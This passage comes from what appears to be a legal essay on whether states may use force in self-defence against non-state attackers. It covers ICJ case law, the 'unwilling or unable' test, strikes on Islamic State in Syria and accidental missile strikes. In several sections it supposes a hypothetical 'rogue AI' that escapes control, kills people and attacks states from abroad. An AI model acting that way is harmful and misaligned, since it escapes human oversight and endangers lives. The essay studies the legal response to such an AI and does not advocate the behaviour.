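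If Kooijmans was right, the second ground was enough by itself, and the court could have reached the same conclusion without deciding whether an armed attacker must be a state. The paragraph gives this some support, because the court distinguished the 2001 resolutions by where the threat came from. If only a state could be an armed attacker, the location would hardly matter, because an attack by a group alone would never qualify. An article in JUSTICE, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, advocates for Israel's position, but it correctly notes that the paragraph is ambiguous, and it suggests that the paragraph may leave room for self-defence on other facts.

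The court's wording allows the state-only reading too. The court put the absence of a foreign state first and introduced the question of control with the word "also". A defender of that reading can therefore argue that each ground was sufficient on its own, and that the remark about the resolutions only answered an extra argument Israel had made.

Higgins voted with the majority despite her objections because she doubted that building a wall, which involves no force, falls under self-defence. Even if it did, she added, nobody had shown that the chosen route was necessary and proportionate. The statement about attacks "by one State" is the court's plainest endorsement of the state-only reading, but the court gave no argument for it and could have reached the same result on Higgins's grounds.

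### Congo v. Uganda (2005)

Seventeen months later the court ruled on a case about fighting in Congo. Ugandan troops had entered eastern Congo with the Congolese government's consent and stayed after relations broke down. According to the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), Uganda relied on self-defence from 11 September 1998 to 10 July 1999, and on consent before and after that period. Uganda said it was responding to attacks by the Allied Democratic Forces (ADF), a Ugandan rebel group with bases in eastern Congo.

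In paragraph 146 of its judgment, the International Court of Justice (2005) noted that Uganda had never claimed that the army of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) attacked it. Uganda complained of attacks by the ADF, and the court found no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government had been involved in them, directly or indirectly. The court applied Article 3(g) and found that the attackers were not bands sent by the DRC or on its behalf. Even if the attacks were counted together, which might have made them grave enough, they "still remained non-attributable to the DRC".

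In paragraph 147 the court concluded that the circumstances for self-defence "by Uganda against the DRC" were not present. It therefore saw no need to decide whether and under what conditions modern international law allows self-defence "against large-scale attacks by irregular forces". It did not need to rule on necessity and proportionality either, so its criticism of how far Ugandan troops had advanced was not part of the basis for its decision.

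These two paragraphs are hard to reconcile unless the words "against the DRC" matter. Uganda had sent thousands of troops deep into the country, helped Congolese rebels and taken territory from the government. It needed an attack by Congo to justify a war of that kind. Uganda could perhaps have justified a raid on the ADF's camps without one, but it had gone so far beyond such raids that the court could leave their legality open. On this interpretation, the judgment does not decide whether states can act in self-defence against armed groups.

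Supporters of the state-only reading can interpret it differently. The ADF had carried out attacks and was on Congolese soil, so if a group could be an armed attacker, at least the part of Uganda's campaign directed against the ADF should have raised the question of self-defence. The court stopped once it found that the attacks were not attributable to Congo, so it arguably treated attribution as a condition of any self-defence on another state's territory. But the court said it was leaving the matter open, and it is hard to see why it would have done so if it thought the Wall opinion had already settled the point.

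Two judges thought the Court should have answered the question. Kooijmans wrote again, this time about territory where government authority has all but disappeared. He argued that attacks by irregulars from such an area are still armed attacks even though they cannot be attributed to the territorial state, and that it would be unreasonable to deny the victim a right of self-defence merely because no state had attacked it. The victim would still have to show that the attack was grave enough and that its response was necessary and proportionate. Kooijmans left open whether to call that response self-defence, an act of necessity or law enforcement abroad.

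Bruno Simma, the German judge, agreed with him and criticised the court more strongly. He accepted that the restrictive view of Article 51 had prevailed for a long time, but argued that practice and legal opinion since 11 September 2001 meant the court urgently needed to reconsider it. He read the two resolutions of that month as affirming that large-scale attacks by non-state actors can be armed attacks. He thought the court had caused much of the confusion with its Nicaragua judgment and had now missed a chance to clear it up. Both judges nevertheless voted with the majority that Uganda had used force unlawfully.

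The court also confirmed that under customary law a state must not acquiesce in organised activities on its territory that involve force and aim at terrorist acts or civil strife elsewhere. Uganda complained that Congo had broken this duty by letting anti-Ugandan rebels operate from the border region. The court rejected the complaint for the years before 1997, because neither government had been able to stop the rebels' activities in such a remote area, and a failure to act in those circumstances did not amount to toleration. As in the Caroline affair, a government could fail to stop an attacker without being at fault.

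### The weight of the rulings and the position since 2005

An advisory opinion does not bind any state, and under the court's statute a judgment binds only the parties to the case. For all other states, both kinds of ruling are authoritative evidence of what the law is, and governments usually treat them with respect. Higgins suggested that when the court finds a situation illegal in an advisory opinion, UN members should have the same obligation not to recognise or assist it as after a binding finding by the Security Council. Her suggestion concerned findings of illegality, such as the finding on the wall itself, and did not extend to every sentence of the reasoning. Three of the fifteen judges openly disagreed with the sentence relevant here.

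The court has not resolved the question since. In 2007 it confirmed the "effective control" test for attribution, but in a case about genocide in Bosnia, not self-defence. In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence, it remarked that the principle of territorial integrity is confined to relations between states. This fits the idea that Article 2(4) binds only states, but does not settle who can commit an armed attack. When the court returned to Congo v. Uganda in 2022, it set compensation at $325 million and did not revisit the law on the use of force. In July 2024 it advised that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful, but it read the General Assembly's request as not covering Israel's conduct in Gaza in response to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which would have been the most obvious occasion to revisit paragraph 139. In December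 2025 Tsagourias was still citing the Wall opinion, Congo v. Uganda and the 2003 Oil Platforms judgment as authority for the traditional approach.

Opinion outside the court has moved further. In 2007 the Institut de Droit International, a private association of leading international lawyers, resolved that Article 51 applies "as a matter of principle" to armed attacks by non-state actors, in a passage that JUSTICE quotes. But Tsagourias, who rejects the view that such attacks must be attributable to a state, says that view is still prevalent among scholars.

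The state-only reading has better arguments than the court gave for it. Article 2(4) forbids force between states, and self-defence is easiest to understand as an exception under which a state loses that protection by attacking another, so a state that has attacked nobody keeps it. The reading also gives other governments a definite test, which is whether the evidence connects the attack to the state whose territory the defender wants to strike. In Congo v. Uganda, the court said that Article 51 justifies force only within "strict confines" and not to protect "perceived security interests" beyond them, and it pointed to the Security Council as an alternative.

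The main weakness of this reading is that it protects the territorial state by limiting who can count as an attacker. The law could give that state the same protection by accepting that a group can commit an armed attack and requiring a separate justification for crossing the border. Kooijmans partly took this approach in his 2005 opinion, since he still required necessity and proportionality, but he said little about what the defender would owe a government that was willing to help.

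### What the court's rulings imply for a rogue AI

The state-only reading rules out self-defence against a rogue AI, however many people it kills, because no state has sent it or controls it. If the Security Council were deadlocked and the territorial state refused to act or to consent to an operation, the victim state would be in the gap that Jennings described.

The dissenters' view of Article 3(g) would change this only in marginal cases. Suppose a government finds a rogue AI on its territory and gives it no instructions, but knowingly keeps it supplied with electricity and computing power while it attacks a rival state. The 1986 majority would probably have seen this as logistical support, which in its view may be unlawful but is not an armed attack. Schwebel might have called it substantial involvement. But Article 3(g) refers to armed bands, groups, irregulars and mercenaries, so even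 on his reading a lawyer would first have to explain how software fits that list.

The second ground in the Wall opinion applies if the system is running on the victim's own territory or on territory it controls. The victim can then cut off the electricity or seize the machines under its ordinary powers, and does not need to invoke Article 51. For copies running abroad, this ground does not rule out self-defence.

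The question the court left open in 2005 looks more promising for a victim, but it concerned "irregular forces", meaning fighters outside a regular army, and everyone in the case was arguing about human rebels. If the court held that such forces can commit an armed attack without a state behind them, it would remove one obstacle for the victim of a rogue AI but leave open whether the attacker has to consist of people.

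The scale-and-effects test does not decide that either, even though a rogue AI might well do as much damage as an army. In the Nicaragua judgment, the court assumed that a state had sent armed bands to carry out an operation, and used the comparison with regular troops to measure how serious the operation was. Kooijmans later applied the same comparison to irregulars whom no state had sent, because Article 51 does not specify who the attacker must be. The article also does not specify whether the attacker must be human, so his reasoning could extend to a machine, but neither he nor Simma had any reason to consider the possibility.

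## Force against Islamic State in Syria and the rights of the territorial state

From September 2014, a coalition led by the United States bombed Islamic State in Syria for years. The Islamist armed group, which diplomatic documents call ISIL or Da'esh, had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria. Iraq asked for help and let foreign aircraft bomb the group on Iraqi soil. Syria never invited the coalition, whose members did not claim that Syria had attacked Iraq through the group. They therefore had to explain to the Security Council why they could bomb a country that was not the attacker. The International Court of Justice has never had to decide a case of this kind.

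### How states justified the strikes

In the United States' *Letter dated 23 September 2014 from the Permanent Representative* (2014), Samantha Power, the American ambassador to the United Nations, relied mainly on the defence of Iraq to justify strikes in Syria. Islamic State was training, planning and raising money in Syrian safe havens and attacking Iraq from them, and Iraq had asked the United States to lead strikes there. Power wrote that states must be able to defend themselves when a threat comes from a country whose government is "unwilling or unable to prevent the use of its territory" by the attackers. She said, without offering evidence, that Syria had shown that it "cannot and will not confront these safe havens effectively itself". She also reported strikes on the Khorasan Group, a set of al-Qaeda members in Syria. The legal basis for those strikes was thinner, because she mentioned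 only "terrorist threats" and no attack that had happened or was about to happen.

America's allies mostly used different wording. The United Kingdom's *Identical letters dated 25 November 2014 from the Permanent Representative* (2014) cited the collective self-defence of Iraq and Iraq's request. Chachko and Deeks (2016), in *Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?*, point out that Britain's letters to the Council never expressly mentioned unwillingness or inability, although Prime Minister David Cameron used both terms in Parliament in November 2015. France (2015) also cited Iraq's request, and called Islamic State a "direct and extraordinary threat" to its own security.

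Germany joined the military action against Islamic State in Syria after the group killed 130 people in Paris on 13 November 2015. Germany's *Letter dated 10 December 2015 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2015) reported military measures against the group. Its central argument was that Islamic State had occupied a part of Syria over which the Syrian government did not at that time exercise effective control. States attacked from that area could therefore, it argued, defend themselves there "even without the consent of the Government of the Syrian Arab Republic" (quoted in Urs, *Effective Territorial Control by Non-State Armed Groups and the Right of Self-Defence*, 2017).

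Six months later Belgium (2016) repeated most of this passage but left out the words about consent. It called the situation "exceptional" and added that its measures were directed against Islamic State "and not against the Syrian Arab Republic". Norway had made a similar statement a few days earlier.

The German formula is narrower than the American one because it covers only territory where the government has lost control. It would not allow a strike in a region where the government is in charge but tolerates a group or polices it badly. Chachko and Deeks reproduce an American letter of May 1970 that made a similar argument, defending operations in Cambodia on the ground that its government no longer had any effective control over the border areas.

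It is less clear that Germany meant to propose a separate rule. On 1 December 2015 the German government had told its parliament that Syria was "not able and/or unwilling" to stop the attacks. Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, said in April 2016 that a government's loss of effective control over an area is perhaps the clearest evidence that it is unable to act there. On that view, Germany was applying the American test to a case where inability was easiest to show.

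### Resolution 2249 and Syria's protests

Germany, Belgium and Norway also cited resolution 2249, which the Security Council adopted a week after the Paris attacks. The Council described Islamic State as an "unprecedented threat" to international peace and security. It called on capable states to take "all necessary measures, in compliance with international law" on the territory the group controlled, and to eradicate its safe haven in Iraq and Syria.

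The resolution did not make any illegal strike lawful, although it used "all necessary measures", the Council's usual phrase for authorising force. It only called on states to act, did not invoke Chapter VII of the Charter, and limited the call to measures that were already lawful. Urs adds that by treating Islamic State as a single threat across two countries, the Council passed over the difference between Iraq, which had asked for help, and Syria, which had not.

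A supporter of the strikes could answer that the Council knew the coalition was already bombing Syria and still urged states to redouble their efforts. But Russia was by then bombing in Syria with the Syrian government's consent, so it could vote for the text without accepting that anyone else had a right to be there.

In *Identical letters dated 29 December 2015 from the Permanent Representative* (2016), Syria's ambassador, Bashar Ja'afari, answered a British letter of 3 December that had relied on Article 51 and resolution 2249. He noted that the resolution did not fall under Chapter VII and stressed respect for every state's sovereignty. He also called it a "dangerous precedent" to intervene in Syria at another government's request. He had a good argument on this point, since Iraq could ask for help in defending itself but could not give permission on Syria's behalf.

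Ja'afari's main complaint was that the coalition had not coordinated with Damascus. He listed an ongoing act of aggression by "an armed force" among the conditions of Article 51, but he did not argue that only a state can commit an armed attack. He wrote that Syria was fighting Islamic State and was ready to cooperate with anyone else willing to fight it, as it already did with Russia. Syria had an interest in presenting itself this way, and the same letter accused Britain of supporting terrorism. But a government at war with a group is not obviously unwilling to confront it. Western governments had political reasons for refusing to work with President Bashar al-Assad, but these were not evidence that he would have refused to cooperate.

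Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered the German mission against Islamic State in *Die Linke v. Federal Government and Federal Parliament*. In its September 2019 order, which Tsagourias quotes, the court found it "at least tenable" to treat attacks by non-state actors as grounds for self-defence. It added that the wording of Article 51 does not absolutely prohibit defensive measures that harm third parties, such as the states from which these actors operate. The court decided only whether the government's position was defensible, a much lower standard than whether it was correct.

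### The "unwilling or unable" test and the Bethlehem Principles

In July 2015, the Dutch government gave its parliament a short version of the "unwilling or unable" test. Under this version, the victim of an armed attack by an armed group may act on another state's territory without that state's consent if the group used the territory to carry out the attack and the state is unable or unwilling to end the group's activities.

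Governments have never agreed on what "unwilling" and "unable" mean, or on how much proof a victim state needs. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, collects the factors that writers have suggested for judging ability. They include how the state responded to earlier attacks, whether it has the resources to deal with the group, and its reputation for obeying international law. The last factor invites abuse, because it lets a powerful state treat a government's unpopularity as evidence of incapacity. Terranova would drop the word "unable". She expects it to expose the poorest countries to foreign force once armed groups use AI that those countries cannot counter. "Unable" is even harder to apply to a state that unknowingly hosts an AI system acting alone.

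"Unwilling" has a different problem, because a government that funds, trains and shelters a group is unwilling to stop it but may also be "substantially involved" in its attacks under the 1974 definition of aggression. In that case the state is an armed attacker and the victim may fight it directly. Tsagourias objects that nobody has said where unwillingness ends and substantial involvement begins.

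In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former principal legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published the Bethlehem Principles, the most detailed attempt to set out rules on self-defence against armed groups. Under Principle 7 a state may also act against those who take a direct part in an attack by providing "material support essential to the attacks". Tsagourias considers this a demanding standard, close to the court's requirement of effective control.

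Under Bethlehem's Principles 11 and 12, a victim state does not need the territorial state's consent to use force against an armed group if the territorial state is unwilling or unable to restrain that group. A state that refuses to agree to a reasonable and effective plan of action counts as unwilling. In practice, the victim can propose a joint plan and use force only if the other government rejects it, but the victim also judges whether its own plan was reasonable. Bethlehem meant the principles to "work with the grain" of the Charter and customary law, but Tsagourias notes that he gave no legal basis for setting consent aside. The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia have acknowledged the principles, though not all three did so explicitly, and few other governments have followed.

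### Which states accept the test

On 10 October 2016, Chachko and Deeks counted ten states that had explicitly endorsed the test, three that had done so implicitly and six that objected. They classed another ten entries, one of which covered a group of Arab states, as "ambiguous". The United Nations has 193 members, so most had taken no recorded position.

Their method also favours the test, because they classified each state by the closest it had ever come to accepting the test, even if it had later condemned others for relying on it. Iran therefore appears as an implicit supporter because it had struck Kurdish groups in Iraq on similar grounds. This is a fair way to record what governments have said at one time or another, but it is weaker evidence of custom, since a government that claims a right for itself and denies it to its rivals has not accepted a general rule.

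Mexico tried to get governments to state their views in the abstract. On 24 February 2021 it called an Arria-formula meeting, an informal gathering of the Security Council that outsiders may attend. Thirty-three other states spoke, including 13 of the Council's 15 members. Mexico's summary (2021) records that there was "as yet, no common view" on force against armed groups abroad. Most speakers agreed that a government's silence should not count as acceptance of another state's claim of self-defence.

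In *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* (Just Security, 2021), the legal scholar Adil Haque classifies the speakers by their statements. The table shows his classification next to the earlier count.

| Position | Chachko and Deeks, October 2016 | Just Security, on the meeting of February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts force without the territorial state's consent | Explicitly: Australia, Canada, Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Netherlands, Russia, Turkey, United Kingdom, United States. Implicitly: Belgium, Iran, South Africa | Australia, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Netherlands, Turkey, United Kingdom, United States |
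| Accepts it only where state authority is completely absent | No such category | Austria |
| Ambiguous | Ten entries, including France, India and Norway | France, India, Norway, Pakistan, Qatar, Russia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines |
| Rejects it | Brazil, Cuba, Ecuador, Mexico, Syria, Venezuela | Brazil, China, Mexico, Sri Lanka |

The other 13 speakers either avoided the question or answered it too vaguely to classify. Haque puts Vietnam among them, while Tsagourias cites Vietnam as a critic of the test. Haque thinks the states that reject such force are right about the law, but he keeps that opinion separate from his count.

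The statements show that one label can cover very different positions. Russia accepted that a terrorist attack can be an armed attack, but said that a victim state must ask for the territorial government's consent if that government is fighting the terrorists and open to cooperation, however bad relations are. India listed three conditions, including that the host state actively supports the attack. Haque thinks India probably meant all three to apply together, which would make its position much stricter than the American one. Most supporters required an actual or imminent attack from the territory in question, but the United States did not. The day after the meeting, it bombed facilities in Syria used by Iraqi militias, although nobody alleged that Syria had directed or even supported them.

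Mexico returned to the subject four years later in a position paper attached to its *Identical letters dated 10 January 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025). It counted at least 78 invocations of Article 51 since 2021 and rejected the test categorically. Mexico also explained that so few governments protest because the Council does not circulate self-defence letters to all UN members, and a small mission may never learn of a letter it would want to answer. Since 2022 Mexico had asked a General Assembly committee that works by consensus to debate the issue, but a minority of states had blocked the request. Mexico said all of them had relied on the test.

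The point about silence is convincing, because a government that never saw a letter could not have objected to it. Mexico's account of the case law is less reliable. It wrote that in Congo v. Uganda the International Court of Justice had reaffirmed a ban on force against armed groups abroad without consent or the Security Council's authorisation. The court had in fact left open the question of self-defence against such groups.

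Brunnée and Toope (2018), in *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors*, concluded that the test's supporters had not won consistent and widespread support for it, and nothing at the 2021 meeting contradicts that conclusion. A significant group of militarily active states accepts the test, but others, including China and Brazil, openly reject it, so it does not have enough support to be a rule of customary international law.

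### Practice since October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Hezbollah fired on Israel from Lebanon. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, attacked Israel and merchant ships in the Red Sea. Israel struck Hezbollah inside Lebanon and sent troops across the border in autumn 2024. Lebanon condemned Israeli strikes on its territory as violations of its sovereignty in several letters, including one in August 2024. Syria had protested similarly in November 2023 about strikes on its own territory.

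The United States and the United Kingdom began bombing the Houthis in Yemen in January 2024. The Security Council had just noted, in resolution 2722, that states may defend their vessels from attack, but it did not mention targets on land. Iran called the strikes a blatant violation of Yemen's sovereignty. Since Iran backs the Houthis and is not the territorial state, its protest carries less weight than Lebanon's. Yemen's internationally recognised government was itself at war with the Houthis, so the case is little evidence of what a victim state may do against the wishes of the territorial government.

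Two events in 2025 fit the test badly. In June Israel attacked Iran itself and, as Tsagourias reports, told the Security Council that Iran was substantially involved with terrorist organisations. In 2001, by contrast, Israel had accused Syria of helping Hezbollah but had acted only against Hezbollah. In September 2025 Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha, the capital of Qatar, which was mediating between Israel and Hamas. The Council's members, including the United States, condemned the strike without naming Israel and declared support for Qatar's sovereignty and territorial integrity. Even governments that accept the test did not defend the strike, probably because Qatar had a functioning government that other states could easily approach.

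Assad fell in December 2024, and Syria's new government joined the coalition against Islamic State in November 2025. By 2026, the coalition could therefore ask Syria for consent, which it had acted without since 2014. But in December 2025 Tsagourias still described the legal status of the test as unsettled.

### Force within a state and force against it

Belgium's assurance that it was not acting against Syria reflects an argument about Article 2(4), which forbids force "against the territorial integrity or political independence" of a state. Some lawyers say that a state that intends to hit only an armed group does not use force against the country where the group is, although it may still violate that country's sovereignty. Tsagourias sees some support for this in the wording of the article, but acknowledges that lawyers disagree on whether Article 2(4) requires hostile intent.

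The distinction between force "within" a state and force "against" it does not solve the problem, because the territorial state suffers the same harm whatever the intervening state intends. Foreign aircraft enter its airspace, destroy buildings and roads, and may kill its citizens, and its government loses the power to decide who may use force in its own country. Only the intervening state knows its real aim, so any invader could claim to be pursuing a gang. The International Law Association, a private body of international lawyers, rejected the distinction in its 2018 report on aggression and the use of force. Tsagourias quotes its conclusion that force inside another state, even in strikes limited to a non-state actor, "must be considered as within the notion of force" in Article 2(4).

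Some governments have objected to such operations as uses of force. Ja'afari invoked the ban on the threat or use of force in his letter of December 2015, and in 2025 Mexico called operations of this kind an illegal use of force. Tsagourias understates these objections by calling the issue largely academic, on the ground that the governments concerned usually complain about sovereignty and not about Article 2(4). In any case, a violation of sovereignty also needs a justification, as Britain accepted when it expressed regret over the Caroline.

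A state remains protected against foreign force even in territory its government no longer controls. When the bombing of Syria began, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon remarked that the strikes had hit areas no longer under the government's effective control. Urs replies that a state keeps its sovereignty over lost territory for as long as the state exists. Otherwise a country would lose its protection as soon as rebels captured a province, when it was least able to defend itself.

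### What could justify the force to the territorial state

The simplest case is one where the territorial government consents. The operation then does not violate the state's sovereignty, provided the foreign forces stay within what the government allowed. Iraq, for example, consented to the bombing of Islamic State on its territory. But if consent were always required, even a government that shelters the attackers could veto the victim's defence. In a civil war, it may also be unclear who can consent for the state.

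Many supporters of the "unwilling or unable" test treat it as part of necessity. The victim state has no need to use force if the local police or army can stop the attack, but it may have no alternative if they cannot or will not. The International Law Association took this view in 2018, and *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* (Gill and Tibori-Szabó, 2019) discusses the test under necessity and proportionality. The United States made a similar argument in August 2022, when it told the UN Security Council that it had struck militias in Syria only after non-military options had proved inadequate.

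This limit on self-defence makes good sense because it stops a victim from bombing a country whose government could have dealt with the problem. It does not explain why the territorial state must put up with the bombing. Necessity shows that the victim needs to use force somewhere, but a state that has attacked nobody can reply that the victim's need does not take away its own rights. The South African lawyer Dire Tladi makes this objection. Marxsen and Peters, in *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors*, summarise his position as holding that self-defence against an "innocent" state is unlawful.

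One possible reply draws on the law of neutrality. In a war between two states, a neutral state must not let either side use its territory for military operations. If it fails to prevent this, the other side may act there. Deeks (2012), in *Unwilling or Unable*, the leading article on the test, traces it to this law, which states codified in several Hague Conventions of 1907. A neutral too weak to expel foreign troops could also come under attack, which explains why the test includes "unable" as well as "unwilling".

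The 1907 rules, however, come from a period when states could lawfully go to war, and they govern wars between states. John Stevenson, the State Department's legal adviser, relied on neutrality in 1970 to defend American operations in Cambodia, but he conceded that the Charter had changed the situation. He claimed only that a belligerent may act on neutral territory if the Charter's standards are met. On his account, the victim must already have permission to use force under Article 51 and cannot get it from neutrality. The dispute is over whether Article 51 extends to the territory of an uninvolved state.

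Another argument relies on the territorial state's breach of duty. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. A government that tolerates an armed group breaks this duty and so has a weaker objection to the use of force on its territory. This justification is the most intuitive, and it fits the Taliban in 2001 well.

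But breaking that duty does not normally give the victim a right to bomb the state responsible. That state may owe compensation, and the victim may respond with peaceful countermeasures, such as suspending obligations it owes to that state. The court held in the Nicaragua case that a minor unlawful use of force does not entitle the victim to reply with force, so it is hard to see why a failure of policing should. A government that did its best and failed has not broken the duty. The argument from breach is therefore least useful in the situation that Germany and Belgium described, where a government has lost control of the area.

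### Article 21 of the articles on state responsibility

Tsagourias thinks each of these approaches leaves a gap, and proposes to separate the right to use force from the excuse for violating the territorial state's rights. Drawing on a wider argument about the meaning of "armed attack", he argues that Article 51 permits the victim to use force against whoever carried out the attack. That force may also violate the sovereignty of a state that attacked nobody. Under Article 21 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, an act is not wrongful if it is "a lawful measure of self-defence taken in conformity with the Charter". Tsagourias therefore considers the violation excused, because it is incidental to a lawful defence.

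This approach has clear advantages over the other justifications. The victim does not have to accuse the territorial state of anything, so the argument works even when the government there was merely unable to act. It also admits that the strike infringes that state's rights, which the distinction between "within" and "against" tends to hide. The territorial state may still be owed compensation, because Article 27 of the same text leaves open whether a state that relies on such an excuse must pay for material losses it causes others.

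It is doubtful, though, that Article 21 protects a defender against claims by a third state. James Crawford, who steered the articles to completion, gave examples in 1999 of what self-defence may excuse, such as trespassing on another state's territory or disrupting its trade, but they all concerned obligations owed "towards the aggressor". The Commission left open how Article 21 affects other states. Tsagourias argues that the article is a general rule and should cover incidental harm to any state, which is a reasonable proposal.

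The argument also risks being circular. Article 21 excuses only lawful self-defence, and Tsagourias accepts that it cannot widen the right. If Article 51 does not allow force on the territory of an uninvolved state, the strike was never lawful self-defence and Article 21 does not apply. The victim must therefore first show that Article 51 allows such force, which Tladi denies. Article 21 can explain what happens to the territorial state's claim only once that dispute is settled.

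Article 26 of the articles on state responsibility poses another problem if, as the International Law Association says, such strikes are force under Article 2(4). It rules out excuses for breaches of peremptory norms, the few rules from which states may never depart. Tsagourias replies that only the ban on aggression clearly has this status, not the ban on all uses of force. Other leading scholars disagree, and if they are right, his solution fails unless the strike falls outside Article 2(4).

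These operations also raise the question of whether the territorial state may respond with force. Iraq claimed in 2016 that it could invoke Article 51 over Turkish troops on its soil, and Syria made a similar claim against the United States in 2021. If the foreign operation is lawful self-defence, the territorial state has no right to resist it by force. A state that has done nothing wrong would then be barred from firing on foreign aircraft that bombed its territory because another government judged this necessary.

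A state attacked by a human armed group owes the territorial state a separate justification for using force there, and the strength of that justification depends heavily on how the territorial state has behaved. The victim has the best case when the government knows about the attacks, could stop them, and refuses both to act and to cooperate. The case is also respectable when the government has lost the area entirely, as Austria accepted in 2021, though the territorial state may then deserve compensation. When the government is competent, blameless and willing to help, only consent or Security Council authorisation is a convincing justification, and even most supporters of the "unwilling or unable" test would not claim a right to strike.

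## Weapons that strike by mistake and whether an armed attack requires intention

Al-Qaeda and Islamic State meant to attack the states they attacked, so the governments that fought them never had to ask whether an armed attack requires intention. A state harmed by a rogue AI might have to, because international law does not recognise software as having a mind. Lawyers have mostly discussed the question in relation to accidents, where a weapon goes off without an order, hits the wrong target or damages a ship that nobody chose to attack. If an accident can be an armed attack, an AI system's lack of a legally recognised mind would not prevent it from counting as an armed attacker.

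### The Indian missile that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 an Indian cruise missile landed in Pakistan, though India said nobody had ordered an attack. It was reportedly a BrahMos, a supersonic missile developed by India and Russia. South Asia Times' *Indian Accidental Missile Launch into Pakistan* quotes Major General Babar Iftikhar, the Pakistani military's spokesman, as saying that air defence staff picked up the object over India at 6:43 in the evening, that it suddenly turned towards Pakistan, and that it fell near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50. The missile carried no warhead. *India Accidentally Fires Unarmed Missile into Pakistan* (Gluck, 2022) reports that it damaged civilian property but killed nobody.

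Two days later, India's Defence Ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, called the incident "deeply regrettable" and ordered an inquiry, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). But in a March 2024 reply to the Delhi High Court, summarised in The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*, the Indian Air Force attributed the launch to human error. The Air Force said the missile's combat connectors had stayed attached to a junction box, the convoy commander had not made sure they were disconnected, and the combat team had ignored warnings.

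Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani research institute, rules out an accident and thinks India most likely fired the missile on purpose. That is hard to believe, since India had little to gain from sending an unarmed missile to a provincial town. But Pakistan could not have checked India's explanation in March 2022, and India changed it two years later.

Iftikhar said the object had "violated Pakistan's air space". That describes a breach of sovereignty, which is a lesser wrong than an armed attack. Pakistan condemned the incident, but Gluck found no sign that it had publicly threatened to retaliate.

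The incident is weak evidence that Pakistan did not regard an unintended strike as an armed attack. The damage was too slight to meet the scale-and-effects test, whatever India had intended. The strike was over before anyone could have responded, and both countries had nuclear weapons and good reason to stay calm. If the missile had carried a live warhead and hit a crowded building, Pakistan would have had to decide what to do without knowing whether anybody in India had given an order.

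### Mines and missiles in the Oil Platforms case

The International Court of Justice has discussed intention most directly in the Oil Platforms case. During the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s, both sides laid mines in the Persian Gulf, and neutral shipping suffered badly. The United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in October 1987 and April 1988, claiming self-defence both times. The International Court of Justice (2003) held that the United States had to prove that Iran had attacked it, and found that the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile that hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker flying the American flag.

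The court then found, in paragraph 64, that even if Iran was behind all the incidents before the first American strike, they would not have amounted to an armed attack on the United States, partly because of how the weapons had been aimed. A missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away "could not have been aimed at the specific vessel" and had simply been programmed to hit something in Kuwaiti waters. The United States accused an Iranian vessel, the Iran Ajr, of laying mines, but the court saw no evidence that this minelaying was "aimed specifically at the United States". Nor had anyone shown that the mine that hit the Bridgeton, another American-flagged ship, was laid with the "specific intention" of damaging it or any other American vessel.

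Taken literally, these remarks make an intention to harm a particular state part of the definition of an armed attack. This would have the strange result that a government could mine a busy shipping lane and sink the ships of ten countries without having attacked any of them, because it did not care whose ships it sank.

The court's remarks make more sense if it was trying to identify the victim. Iran was at war with Iraq, so a mine in the Gulf was not obviously meant for the Americans. The United States was not claiming to defend other countries' shipping, so it had to show an attack on itself. In the same paragraph, the court noted that the Sea Isle City was in Kuwaiti waters when the missile hit it, and that a third ship, the Texaco Caribbean, was American-owned but did not fly the American flag. Both points fit this reading. The Bridgeton is harder to explain because it did fly the American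 flag. If the only question was whether the United States was the victim, that flag should have largely answered it.

The court may instead have treated intention as a measure of gravity. It concluded that the incidents, even taken together, were not among the "most grave" forms of force. A deliberate campaign against one country's ships is more serious than a stray mine. On this reading, hostile intention can help make an incident an armed attack, but heavy enough damage might be sufficient without it.

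The court's treatment of the second American strike supports a flexible reading. In April 1988 a mine damaged an American warship, the USS Samuel B. Roberts, and injured ten sailors. The United States told the Security Council that Iran had intended its mines to damage or sink American vessels. The court did not base its decision on that allegation. It did not rule out that mining a single warship could justify self-defence, but it rejected the American claim in view of all the circumstances, including inconclusive evidence that Iran had laid the mine.

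*The Oil Platforms Case*, an article on the judgment, concludes that the court dealt inadequately with the law of self-defence. The criticism is fair on the question of intention. A court that meant to add a new condition to Article 51 would normally explain why, but this one discussed intention in only a few phrases, in a hypothetical part of its reasoning.

The Nicaragua judgment does not settle the point either. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, cites paragraph 195 as authority that an armed attack depends on scale and effects and not on the intentions behind it. The court did set out the scale-and-effects test there, but it did not dismiss intention. Later, when it declined to classify the incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica, it mentioned that it knew little about "their possible motivations". The judges evidently thought that motives could be relevant, but the court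 has never held that an armed attack requires a hostile motive.

### Johnston's view of AI as a means

In *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law*, a 2026 symposium in the US Naval War College's journal International Law Studies, Katie Johnston argues that AI changes very little about the armed attack threshold, even when a system is fully autonomous. In her view, the definition of an armed attack contains no subjective element, such as fault or intention. How or why a decision to use force came about does not matter under the rules on when states may use force, unlike under the rules on conduct in war. It therefore makes no difference whether a human or an AI system initiated the force, or whether either was mistaken.

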